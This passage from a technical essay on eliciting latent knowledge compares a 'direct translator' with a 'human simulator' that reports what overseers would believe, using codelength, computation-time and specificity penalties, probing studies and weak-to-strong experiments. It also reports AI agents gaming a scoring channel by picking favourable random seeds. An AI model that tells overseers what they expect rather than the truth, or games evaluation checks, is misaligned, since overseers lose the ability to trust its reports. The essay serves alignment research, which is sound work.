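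The post's most promising repair is to check for agreement on all possible inputs instead of only the training data, so that the condition contains no information about the data. But an honest answer should differ from the human one on inputs where a person would be wrong, so the condition must apply only to questions that the person should understand. This creates a loophole that the post calls "humans with rocks for brains". A person who understands nothing meets the condition automatically, because it never applies to them.

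Such a person can't be the right model, since the real training answers come from people who understand the questions. The loophole still removes nearly all of the saving, because the saving depends on how rarely a random model of people meets the condition. If a person with no understanding takes 50 bits to describe, at least about one random model in $2^{50}$ meets the condition, so it can save no more than about 50 bits. In the table above, the total for both reporters would rise from 121,000 to about 128,950. The post's author considers this basically fatal to this version of the proposal.

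### Searching for the translation instead of storing it

Christiano and colleagues later reversed the idea and used human beliefs to compress the translation. Suppose the predictor represents the world as quarks. A reporter could store the exact arrangement of quarks that makes up a diamond. Or it could store a few facts (diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and occur in the earth's mantle) and find the arrangement that fits them. The second method might take fewer bits than the human simulator, because a few facts may be enough to identify diamonds, while the simulator needs everything people believe about them.

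The following calculation applies this to the Game of Life numbers and is not from ARC's report. For 1,024-cell objects, the four numbers about each object take 200 bits in total. The rules of the game take 18 bits, one for each combination of a live or dead cell with zero to eight live neighbors. If matching patterns takes 200 bits, as before, and a search routine takes 300 (an invented figure), the translator takes 718 bits instead of 5,320, well under the simulator's 2,200.

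If only the length of the description matters, a translator can contain the human rules about objects and search for patterns that obey them. Its description then need not be much longer than the simulator's, however large the objects become. The low figure depends on ignoring computation time, because a box of 1,024 cells has $2^{1024}$ possible patterns and no computer could try them all. The crossing point in the Game of Life therefore applies to reporters that store their translation.

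This assumes that the rules single out the right patterns. If $2^k$ patterns fit equally well, the reporter needs another $k$ bits to specify the right one. The search must also exclude the human simulator, whose answers fit human beliefs at least as well as the truth does. In the Game of Life, restricting the search to fixed patterns of cells is enough. Christiano and colleagues consider finding such a restriction for a neural network the main difficulty. They hope that one could be learned through training, but are not sure that one exists.

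### Can a reporter be more complex than its predictor?

If there is no limit to how complex translation can be, the problem may seem hopeless, since no training method could find an arbitrarily complex reporter. ARC's definition of success also requires that the reporter add little to the compute the predictor needs.

The two claims are compatible if the bound is relative to the predictor. A translator that is always 1% as complex as its predictor grows without limit as predictors grow, but it always adds little to the total complexity. Christiano and colleagues say that a reporter much simpler than its predictor seems to be the typical case, but their worst case is one where identifying human concepts takes more complexity than the predictor has.

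A relative bound would keep ELK practical, but the complexity penalty would still fail for large enough predictors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the human simulator takes $10^9$ bits and the translator always takes 1% as many bits as the predictor. For a predictor of $10^{10}$ bits, the translator takes $10^8$ bits, so the penalty favors it. At $10^{11}$ bits the two are equal, and for any larger predictor the penalty favors the simulator. The switch happens at a smaller predictor size if larger predictors also contain better models of people that the simulator can reuse.

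Whether even a relative bound holds depends on what counts as knowledge. Suppose the predictor's state records the shape of a lock and the shape of a robber's key, but nothing in its task requires it to work out whether the key fits. If knowledge includes everything that follows from the predictor's state, the reporter has to work out whether the key fits, and the predictor's complexity doesn't limit how hard that is. If knowledge includes only the facts the predictor uses to reduce its loss, there is more reason to expect a bound, because the predictor must already contain a computation that tracks each such fact. The reporter's complexity should then be at most that of this computation, plus an amount that depends only on the human concepts involved. Nobody has proved this, and ARC's criteria for knowledge are too informal to support a proof. Friedl et al. (2026) have since given a formal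 version of ELK using causal influence diagrams, which show how decisions, outcomes and goals affect one another.

A proof could also identify the right translation, even if that translation isn't the simplest. Physicists can show that general relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics under ordinary conditions, which establishes how the terms of the two theories correspond. A similar proof would show that the predictor's model reduces to the human model. But general relativity is a single theory with explicit laws, whereas a trained predictor may combine several incompatible models, mix large-scale variables with small-scale ones, or rely on rules of thumb from which none of the human model's laws follow. Even if a proof exists, finding it could take far more computation than ARC's conditions allow.

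In its more recent plans, ARC aims to use what a model has learned without a separate reporter. Winer (2026) gives a personal account of this approach in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Researchers would monitor training and detect structure as it enters the model. They would use that structure to estimate how likely the model is to fail catastrophically, then train the model to lower the estimate. Tracking structure during training could spare them from having to recover a very complex description of the model afterwards, but they would still have to specify which outcomes count as catastrophic.

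## What human-labelled answers can and cannot tell apart

The direct translator and the human simulator fit perfect labels equally well, so complexity decides between them. Wrong labels favor the simulator, and enough of them can outweigh the advantage of a simpler translator. The calculations below, which no source makes for reporters, show why the two fit perfect labels exactly equally and how many wrong labels it takes to outweigh that advantage.

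### Why the state adds nothing about a person's answer

Let $O$ be the observations, $S$ the predictor's state and $Y$ the person's answer to some question. The person works from $O$ alone, so $Y$ is a function of $O$, and $H(Y\mid O)=0$. It follows that

$$0\le I(Y;S\mid O)=H(Y\mid O)-H(Y\mid O,S)\le H(Y\mid O)=0.$$

Someone who already has the observations therefore learns nothing more about the label from the predictor's state. If people sometimes make random mistakes in labelling, $H(Y\mid O)$ is positive, but the predictor's state still adds no information about the label as long as the mistakes are independent of that state.

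The result doesn't depend on whether the answers are true. Easy questions are those where a person can work out the truth from the observations. On hard questions, the person's answer is still a function of the observations, but no person may be able to compute the truth from them.

### Subtracting what the observations already explain

Probing research has a method for measuring what a representation adds to a baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the baseline $B$ joined to the representation $\phi(X)$, and another on $B$ joined to a vector of zeros. The result is the difference in performance:

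$$\mathrm{Perf}\big([B;\phi(X)]\big)-\mathrm{Perf}\big([B;\mathbf 0]\big).$$

The older practice was to probe the representation alone and subtract the baseline's score. This can mislead if the representation and the baseline contain different information. Suppose a representation encodes part of speech only for words that are ambiguous on their own. A probe would score worse on it than on plain word vectors, because most words are unambiguous, even though the representation holds the information that the word vectors lack. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes, so omitting what the baseline already contains doesn't lower the representation's score.

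Hewitt and colleagues used the method to settle a question from Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers: whether the first layer looks better for syntax only because words are easier to identify there. The baseline is ELMo's embedding layer, and the results are in bits:

| Property | Older method: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
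| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, the gap between the layers halves, so word identity explains part of the first layer's lead but not all of it. (With ideal probes the conditional figure could never be the lower one, so the drop for sentiment must come from imperfect training.)

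With cross-entropy as the measure of performance, conditional probing estimates a conditional form of usable information, the information that a restricted class of probes $\mathcal V$ can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal V}\big(\phi(X)\to Y\mid B\big)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}\big(Y\mid B,\phi(X)\big).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in the class can reach.

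For a reporter, the baseline is the observations and the representation is the predictor's state. If the class contains a reporter that computes the person's answer from the observations, then $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid O)=0$ and the whole expression is zero. A larger class still contains that reporter, so adding capacity leaves the expression at zero.

The measure can be positive only if the class of reporters is too weak to reproduce human inference from the observations. If the best small reporter leaves 0.6 bits of uncertainty per question when it has only the observations, and 0.1 bits when it also has the predictor's state, the state contributes 0.5 bits. It does so because the predictor has already done some of the computation that the small reporter can't do itself. But the measure doesn't show whether the reporter is reading where the diamond is or a variable that tracks what a person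 would believe.

### Why more labels and held-out tests do not help

Perfect labels give both reporters the same data code, so only the model code, which describes the reporter itself, separates them. In Bayesian terms, if a reporter of $C$ bits starts with a probability proportional to $2^{-C}$, then

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{translator}\mid\text{labels})}{\Pr(\text{simulator}\mid\text{labels})}=2^{\,C_{\text{simulator}}-C_{\text{translator}}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\Pr(\text{labels}\mid\text{translator})}{\Pr(\text{labels}\mid\text{simulator})}}_{=1}.$$

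The odds after a billion labels are the same as the odds before the first.

Held-out questions from the same distribution have the same ratio of 1. Widening the distribution to include some hard cases favours the simulator if people still supply the answers. If the two reporters disagree on 2% of the held-out cases, the simulator scores 100% and the translator 98%, because the simulator's answers match the human labels by definition. The translator can therefore tie with the simulator on human-labelled accuracy but never beat it.

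### How many wrong labels a simpler translator can survive

Now suppose people get a share $\varepsilon$ of $n$ yes/no questions wrong, in ways that the human simulator reproduces. If nothing in the translator's answers indicates which labels are wrong, its data code exceeds the simulator's by about

$$n\,H(\varepsilon)=n\left[\varepsilon\log_2\frac1\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2\frac1{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

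bits. Let $A=C_{\text{simulator}}-C_{\text{translator}}$ be the translator's advantage in model code. The simulator has the shorter total code once

$$n>\frac{A}{H(\varepsilon)}.$$

For an invented advantage of 100,000 bits, this gives:

| Share of labels wrong | Extra bits per label | Labels at which the simulator overtakes | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | 1.24 million | 12,400 |
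| 0.1% | 0.011 | 8.8 million | 8,800 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 68 million | 6,800 |
| One in a billion | 0.00000003 | 3.2 trillion | 3,200 |

More accurate labels allow a much larger dataset before the simulator's code becomes shorter than the translator's, but that dataset can contain fewer mistakes, because a rarer mistake is more surprising and takes more bits to correct. Each mistake takes about 8 bits at an error rate of 1% and 31 bits at one in a billion. If $A$ is negative, the simulator has the shorter code from the start, however accurate the labels are.

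Neither reporter can predict random labelling errors, and these make the systematic errors harder to detect. If 5% of the labels are also flipped at random, the extra bits the translator needs per label at $\varepsilon=1\%$ fall from 0.081 to 0.037, and the simulator needs 2.7 million labels to overtake the translator instead of 1.24 million.

The comparison leaves out a third kind of reporter, which translates the state and then applies a patch that reproduces people's known mistakes. Suppose every wrong label comes from one mistake, such as taking a reflection in the vault's glass for a second diamond, and describing that mistake takes 500 bits. If 1% of labels are wrong, the patched translator has a shorter code than the plain one after about 6,200 labels, and a shorter code than the simulator at any number of labels. It would give false answers about reflections but could still report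 a robbery that people could not detect. The full simulator therefore has the shortest code only if people's mistakes are too varied to describe in fewer than $A$ bits.

### ARC's tolerance for errors and its remedies

The inequality formalizes what Christiano and colleagues call the "margin of error". They argue that if training favors the translator on perfect data, it will also favor the translator on data with some small number of mistakes. An earlier post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, listed predictable errors as one of two reasons that training might not favor honest answering.

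ARC's figures are stricter than the ones above. Christiano and colleagues say that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the reporter, one can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. If it takes a billion, they consider a rate of $10^{-9}$. Both amount to at most about one wrong label in the whole dataset. That standard is sensible when nobody knows $A$, because if the translator's advantage is only 20 bits, it would outweigh one wrong label in 10,000 (about 15 bits) but not two (about 27).

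They propose several remedies, each of which lowers $n$, $\varepsilon$ or the penalty for disagreeing with a wrong label.

A more forgiving loss compares the reporter's answer with an alternative and penalizes it only if a person finds it unambiguously worse. An honest answer is then not penalized when people only lean towards disagreeing with it. However, this loss gives little guidance on probabilities, because answering that the diamond has a 10% chance of staying is never unambiguously worse than answering 90%. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest having the reporter answer about one sampled version of events at a time, and estimating probabilities from many samples.

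An AI critic could point out how a person's answer might be wrong. People may then often decline to judge, which is acceptable if enough confident answers remain. Christiano and colleagues think the critic's task is fairly easy for a system that can predict both events and human judgments. In a made-up example, if the critic leads people to skip half the questions and cuts the error rate on the rest from 1% to 0.01%, the translator's extra penalty falls about 110-fold.

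Training on fewer examples also helps, unless the method that speeds up learning favors the simulator, as sharing weights with the predictor might. Christiano and colleagues expect the hardest cases to need a lot of data anyway, because the translator is complex in those cases.

Finally, researchers can recheck or discard the few labels that matter most. If they have some questions on which the two reporters disagree, they could use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example changes a given answer, to find the examples that push the reporter towards imitation. In practice, Christiano and colleagues would also combine labels from people who make different mistakes and add a small set that labellers have checked extremely carefully.

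Even if these remedies work completely, they only restore the tie, which is partly why ARC's report treats data errors as secondary. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave them more weight in an earlier discussion that the report cites.

### Do strong models copy a weak supervisor's mistakes?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether models copy errors in practice. At OpenAI, they trained a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The small model stands in for people, and the large one for an AI system that knows more than they do. Success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

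$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and a student with correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5. Perfect imitation gives 0.

The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on 22 language tasks, but students usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Adding a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they differ from the weak labels, raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student.

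Burns and colleagues expected that with unlimited data the student would imitate its supervisor perfectly, as the codelength inequality also implies. They saw signs of this within a single pass through the data. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell. Stopping training at the peak, which requires the correct answers to identify, improved PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they were copying some mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

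Whether that last result would hold for human mistakes depends on how easily the student can predict them. Burns and colleagues varied how predictable the errors were, using linear probes on a language model's representations of science questions. The supervisors could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisors. When the experimenters instead made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct ones at random, the student was far more accurate than its labels. When they added random noise to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy, filtering out the noise but keeping the systematic errors.

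Burns and colleagues also made imitation trivial by adding the weak label to the prompt as someone's opinion. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. This result is the most relevant to the human simulator, because a model trained on human writing may represent human opinions in a form about as accessible as the label in that prompt. They list the ease of imitating humans as a major difference between the real problem and their experiments. Another is that their student models' pretraining data included human-level answers, which may have made correct answers unusually easy to draw out.

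One of their side experiments is closer to ARC's baseline because it used correct labels on easy cases only. Models fine-tuned on easy chess puzzles improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the training ones. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Which errors a student's capacity lets through

For linear students, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account. Let $f$ be the truth, $f+e$ the supervisor's labels and $P$ the projection onto the functions the student can represent. With enough data the student learns $P(f+e)$, and its mean squared error is

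$$\|P(f+e)-f\|^2=\underbrace{\|(I-P)f\|^2}_{\text{truth it cannot represent}}+\underbrace{\|Pe\|^2}_{\text{errors it can represent}}.$$

More capacity shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. A student that can represent everything copies the supervisor completely, including its errors. The best student can represent the truth but not the supervisor's errors. This is the linear counterpart of a capacity limit that allows the direct translator but rules out the human simulator.

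The supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine the size of the second term. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error depends on whether the largest supervisor error lies among the functions the student can represent. Unlabelled data can't settle this, and Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical unlabelled data in which the best way to weight two supervisors differs. A few correct labels can settle it, and the number needed depends on how many differences between supervisors are unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. The theory covers only squared loss and students whose output is linear in the labels, so it does not cover ordinary fine-tuning.

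A shortage of training examples can also filter errors, even when the student can represent everything the teacher can. In the first setting of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the teacher and student are linear regressions over the same functions, trained without regularization, so the student can differ from the teacher only if it has too few teacher-labelled examples. Once it has as many independent examples as weights, it must reproduce the teacher exactly, and any gain over the teacher disappears.

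*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across 12 pairs of language models, students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. The paper measures similarity by how much more often two models give the same answers than their accuracies would produce by chance. By that measure, the mistakes of leading models were becoming more alike as the models improved, which would make an AI supervisor's errors easier to copy.

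### Newer methods and what they rely on

The strongest recent result comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, with a 4-billion-parameter student and a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. On chat preferences, the agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 in five days, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods.

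One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, separates the truth from the supervisor's errors explicitly. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to err on each kind of input, and combines this with the strong model's own judgment:

$$\Pr(\text{truth}\mid\text{weak label},x)\;\propto\;\Pr(\text{weak label}\mid\text{truth},x)\;\Pr(\text{truth}\mid x).$$

Modelling the labeller's mistakes thus helps to remove them if the last factor is informative. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with production data, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the weak signal they got from the model's own preferences.

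The agents could also submit predictions an unlimited number of times and get back a PGR computed from the correct answers. They exploited this by picking favorable random seeds, and on the mathematics task they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. Nobody could compute a PGR for undetectable robberies, so the 0.97 is evidence only about searches where someone has the correct answers.

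Other methods select which data to train on, much as ARC proposed. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak teacher's hidden states to predict which of its labels are correct, and trains the student on those. Human labellers have no hidden states that researchers can read this way. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers and data with systematic biases, and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. That would help against the human simulator only if confident answers tend to be true, and a simulator can be confident whenever a person would be.

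Another option is to use no labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task at which pretrained models are much better than people. Five annotators were right on 60% of the test questions, while a method without labels reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels was less accurate than this method. However, the method depends on the target concept already being prominent in the model. It did no better than guessing when the target was the experimenters' secret preference for poems that mention the sun.

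A method for eliciting knowledge may pick up a prominent feature instead of the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised methods and probes trained on correct labels for an easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers). They asked which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was right, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The remark lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while stray punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5. On political statements, nearly every method followed the speaker's leaning more closely than the facts, even when prompted about the facts. A character's agreement is a crude version of what a human simulator reports, and it pulled answers away from the truth even though no training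 labels were wrong.

### A control for human simulation

These results suggest a control task for ELK that uses people's real mistakes instead of random labels. The proposal is derived from the definitions above, and no source reports a test of it in this form.

Experimenters would show labellers only part of the evidence, for example two of five cameras, and keep the rest to establish what happened. Each case $i$ then has a true answer $t_i$ and a human answer $y_i$. They train the same reporter design on the same predictor states twice, once for each set of answers, and compare the online codelengths:

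$$\Delta=L(y_{1:N}\mid s_{1:N})-L(t_{1:N}\mid s_{1:N}).$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, this design learns the truth more easily than it learns people's answers. If $\Delta$ is negative, copying people is easier, and training on human labels is likely to produce a simulator.

The cases must include some that people get right. If the questions are yes/no and every case is misleading, every human answer is the opposite of the truth. A reporter could then learn either set of answers by learning the other and reversing it, so $\Delta$ would be close to zero whatever the state contained. If people are right on half of the cases, neither set of answers helps to predict the other. The annotators who were right 60% of the time were close to this level.

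The difference $\Delta$ also helps in choosing the size of a dataset. If both reporters are nearly free of errors, $\Delta$ estimates the advantage $A$ in the earlier inequality, or the length of the patch if a patched translator is the shortest way to reproduce people's mistakes. Suppose people's answers take 3,000 bits and the true ones 1,200. At an error rate of 1%, copying would then overtake translation after about 22,000 labels. Repeating the comparison at several capacities would show whether small reporters learn the truth before the mistakes, which is the condition for a useful cap on capacity.

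Experimenters could test the prediction in a further run by training a reporter only on the cases people get right, then counting how often it gives the true answer on the cases people get wrong. Models trained to err in one context can supply many such cases, but Burns and colleagues found that student models respond very differently depending on the pattern of error, so real human mistakes would be better evidence.

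The control compares only two targets. A reporter might follow a third, as the methods in Canavan and colleagues' experiments followed political leaning, and experimenters can test for a third target only if they think of it. The result also applies only to one predictor and one training procedure, and a larger predictor may need a more complex translation.

A deeper limit is that the experimenters also answer from observations. They see more than the labellers do, in this case all five cameras, but their answers are still a function of what they see, so the derivation at the start of this section applies to them too. A reporter that simulates the experimenters would answer correctly in every case of the control, but would still say that the diamond is safe after a robbery that fools all five cameras.

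## Charging a reporter for time, inputs and dependence on one predictor

No test that people grade can expose a reporter that simulates the graders. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a related result about training in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose people's feedback is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation that training leaves out. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The proof assumes that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so the problem arises even when the agent's knowledge doesn't need to be translated into human terms.

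The theorem does not cover methods that prefer some reporters because of how they compute their answers. The complexity penalty is one such method, and it fails once the translation takes more bits than the human simulator. The alternatives below keep the objective $L(\theta)+\lambda\,C(\theta)$, but $C$ measures something other than length.

### Computation time

A reporter that simulates a person has to run inference over the whole human model of the world, even to answer one question. The direct translator can instead look up what the predictor has already inferred. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider defining $C$ as the time a reporter takes to answer.

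This penalty also seems to fail when the predictor is large. If the predictor has $10^{13}$ nodes, translating one concept may involve a great many of them, while human inference takes no longer. In the Game of Life, the translator compares a pattern with the grid cell by cell, so its time grows in proportion to the objects' size. The simulator works from cell counts, which Christiano and colleagues assume become coarser as the objects grow, so its time grows more slowly.

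But the simulator's time is constant only if it can do the inference exactly, and many real problems are too hard for that. Recovering a message from its encrypted form is an extreme case. A realistic simulator has to stop early and accept some errors, which it could reduce by computing for longer. The translator starts from inference that the predictor has already done. A larger predictor may have done more, so the translator's advantage over the simulator could keep growing.

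The counterexample is a training set whose questions require no hard inference, so the simulator gets a perfect score with little computation. Adding hard problems is not enough, because both reporters may fail on a problem such as decrypting a message. The data must include problems that the translator gets right and a fast simulator gets wrong, and solving them by translation must take less computation than solving them with any improved simulator. Christiano and colleagues cannot rule out that such a dataset could be built, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

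Whether translation is faster on average than simulating a person depends on the mix of training questions. Suppose that simulation takes 1 unit of time on an ordinary question and 10,000 on a hard one that requires long reasoning, while translation takes 100 units on either. Translation is then faster on average if more than about 1% of the training questions are hard. If a larger predictor raises the time for translation to 5,000 units, about half the questions have to be hard for translation to be faster.

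A mixed reporter, which simulates on ordinary questions and translates on hard ones, is faster than one that always simulates or always translates, if it can tell the questions apart with little computation. If 1% of questions are hard, it takes about 2 units on average. An undetectable robbery leaves footage of a quiet room, which a person would judge easily, so the mixed reporter would simulate in the case where ARC needs it to translate.

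Christiano and colleagues would still count a mixture as progress, because it must contain a translator. They suggest having people, helped by AI, search for whatever information lets them do well at the penalized task. If that information includes a translation, people could then use the translation without the shortcuts.

They also hope to make simulation slower by checking answers for consistency across many situations. When the diamond looks safe, a person treats tampering and a successful defense as competing explanations. The simulator's answers can therefore make the two look negatively correlated even if they are independent in the predictor's model. A simulator could learn to hide such patterns, but it would first have to find the human model's errors. Running the full predictor many times to do this would be slow, but an intermediate model twice the size of the human one might find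 the same errors with a tiny fraction of the computation.

Neither codelength nor selectivity accounts for a probe's running time, and none of the probing experiments described so far penalized it. Such a penalty would have little effect on an ordinary probe, because it takes the same number of steps on every input.

### Early and late variables

The predictor computes its forecast of the video last. It should have worked out what happens to the diamond earlier, on the way to that forecast. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose letting the reporter choose which activations to read and penalizing it for all the computation behind them. If $A_q$ is the set it reads for question $q$, the penalty is the average over questions of

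$$\underbrace{\text{time}(A_q)}_{\text{predictor's work to compute them}}+\underbrace{\text{time}(R_\theta)}_{\text{reporter's own work}}.$$

The second term is necessary because a reporter could otherwise read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty. In the pseudocode, the reporter receives just the first video, the actions and the random numbers the predictor uses to sample its variables. The penalty is the time the reporter takes to recompute whatever it needs.

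Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer once the predictor has inferred the theft, while the simulator can answer only after the predictor has inferred whether people will see any sign of the theft.

The counterexample is a case where people's beliefs become predictable before the truth does. A robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if no one can notice. A shortcut reporter stops as soon as it can tell that *either* the diamond will be in the room *or* people will believe that it is. Asked whether the diamond is in the room, the three reporters answer at different points:

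| What the predictor has worked out so far | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shortcut reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber rigs the camera | Reads on | Reads on | "Yes" |
| The robber takes the diamond | "No" | Reads on | – |
| The camera shows a diamond to the end | – | "Yes" | – |

People's beliefs are correct on the training questions, so the shortcut causes no errors there. If it saves time on any of those questions, training may favor it.

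Researchers who probe neural networks make a similar choice when they pick a layer. Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on language models that they had fine-tuned to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Because probes on late layers sometimes reproduced the model's output instead of the correct answer, they propose using the earliest layer $l$ for which

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(l)-0.5\;\ge\;0.95\,\Big(\max_k\mathrm{AUROC}(k)-0.5\Big).$$

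If the best layer scores 0.90, the earliest layer that scores at least 0.88 qualifies. The scores come from held-out data similar to the probe's training data, so the rule requires no labels from contexts where the model errs.

This supports preferring earlier variables, but it does not test ARC's penalty, because the rule fixes one layer for all questions, while the shortcut reporter depends on being able to stop at a different point for each.

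The best layer also varies with the property being probed. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) describes a probe that identifies which source a search query names. It did better on the first layers than on the middle ones, which the paper attributes to the source's name appearing in the query. For preference judgments, *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) reports worse results from the first half of a model than from the second, and the best results from the last layer. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) scores each layer by usable information rather than accuracy.

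Comparing the two setups suggests a further difference. In the SmartVault, people judge from a video that the predictor computes last. People who label a language model's statements often read the same text that the model receives as input. In that case, the simulator's observations are available from the first layer, so a penalty on late layers does not prevent it from using them.

### Limiting or compressing the inputs

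In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new approaches to eliciting latent knowledge. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. Several entries relied on the fact that the two reporters need different parts of the predictor's state, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*.

One idea is to penalize the number of activations a reporter reads. Another is to train a second model, the reconstructor, to predict the observations from the same activations, and penalize the reporter if the reconstructor succeeds. If the reporter can choose different activations for each question, both ideas have the same weakness as the penalty on late variables. Predicting what people will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than finding out what is true.

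Choosing in advance which activations the reporter can read for each question would prevent this. In the Game of Life, for example, answering a question about one place and time might require only the cells near it. But a predictor may keep a list of claims in some internal language. Where it stores a fact could depend on which other facts it stored and in what order, so no small fixed set of activations would reliably contain the answer.

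Probes usually read a fixed part of the model's activations. A part-of-speech probe reads the vector of the word it has to tag, and many of Mallen and colleagues' probes read one layer at the last word of the prompt. These choices are reasonable because a part-of-speech label belongs to a known word, and a model about to answer needs the relevant information at the last word of the prompt. The SmartVault predictor never has to answer questions about the diamond, so its training may not gather the relevant information in one place.

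A third version gives many reporters different random subsets of the activations, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. Such subsets are rare if the simulator needs far fewer activations than the translator. Suppose the translator needs 100 times as many, they share none, and each activation drops out independently. Even at the best dropout rate, only about one subset in 270 contains everything the translator needs but not everything the simulator needs. This calculation is not in ARC's post. A large ensemble could include a few such reporters, but their share shrinks as the ratio of translator to simulator activations grows.

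Probing researchers measure how many inputs a probe uses. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) trains a classifier on neurons from the whole network and ranks them by its weights. Voita and Titov's variational code goes further and removes inputs that do not save enough bits. Both methods select one set of neurons for the whole task, and neither includes a test to distinguish translation from simulation.

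Other entries would use a compressor to reduce the state to a summary $Z$ before passing it to the reporter. $Z$ would contain enough information to answer a large set of questions but not enough to reconstruct the observations. It is meant to keep the facts and discard the details a reporter would need to predict people's beliefs.

However, the best compressor may do the simulation itself. It could work out which worlds a person would consider possible, group them by their answers to the chosen questions, and encode the result as briefly as possible. The summary would reveal nothing beyond those answers and would contain the person's mistakes. In the simplest case, a single yes/no question, the shortest summary is one bit. On the training data, the true answer and the person's answer are the same bit, so the compressor can compute either.

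The Alignment Research Center is unsure whether this counterexample is computationally feasible, since the most direct version lists every possible world. It expects the best practical compressor to translate in some places and simulate in others.

### A penalty for working with many predictors

A direct translator depends on how one particular predictor represents the world. For example, it might determine whether there is a diamond in the room by testing whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal. That test would be meaningless in a predictor that used those nodes for something else. The human simulator needs only the nodes that represent the videos, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way.

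Christiano and colleagues turn this into a specificity penalty. Let $M$ be the predictor, $R$ the reporter, $|M|$ and $|R|$ their complexities, and $E(R,M)$ the penalty people give to $R$'s answers about videos that $M$ generates. Then

$$C(R)=\big[E(R,M)+|M|\big]-\min_{M'}\big[E(R,M')+|M'|\big]+|R|.$$

Taking the minimum means finding the simplest predictor, $M'$, that would also suit the reporter. If people accept the reporter's answers with both predictors, the penalty reduces to $|M|-|M'|+|R|$, which is the reporter's complexity plus the part of the original predictor's complexity that the reporter does not depend on. The reporter's parameters do "double duty", because a description of how two models correspond also describes much of the predictor.

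The counterexample is a simulator that checks the predictor first. It stores a description of the real predictor, compares a randomly chosen part of the predictor it is given with that description before each answer, and outputs nonsense if they differ. It therefore works with only one predictor, as the translator does. Storing the description adds little to $|R|$ if the predictor is simple to describe. A predictor with a huge number of nodes can still be simple if the same few rules govern all of them.

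The Game of Life figures for 1,024-cell objects make this concrete, with complexity in bits. The table assumes that the translator works with nothing simpler than the real predictor, and that the plain simulator works with a trivial one. The last column uses the 18 bits needed for the rules of the game:

| Reporter | Own bits | Penalty if the predictor takes 10,000 bits | Penalty if it takes 18 bits |
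|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 5,320 | 5,320 | 5,320 |
| Human simulator | 2,200 | 12,200 | 2,218 |
| Simulator that checks the whole predictor | 2,200 + predictor | 12,200 | 2,218 |
| Simulator that checks only the predictor's size | 2,200 + a few | 2,214 | 2,205 |

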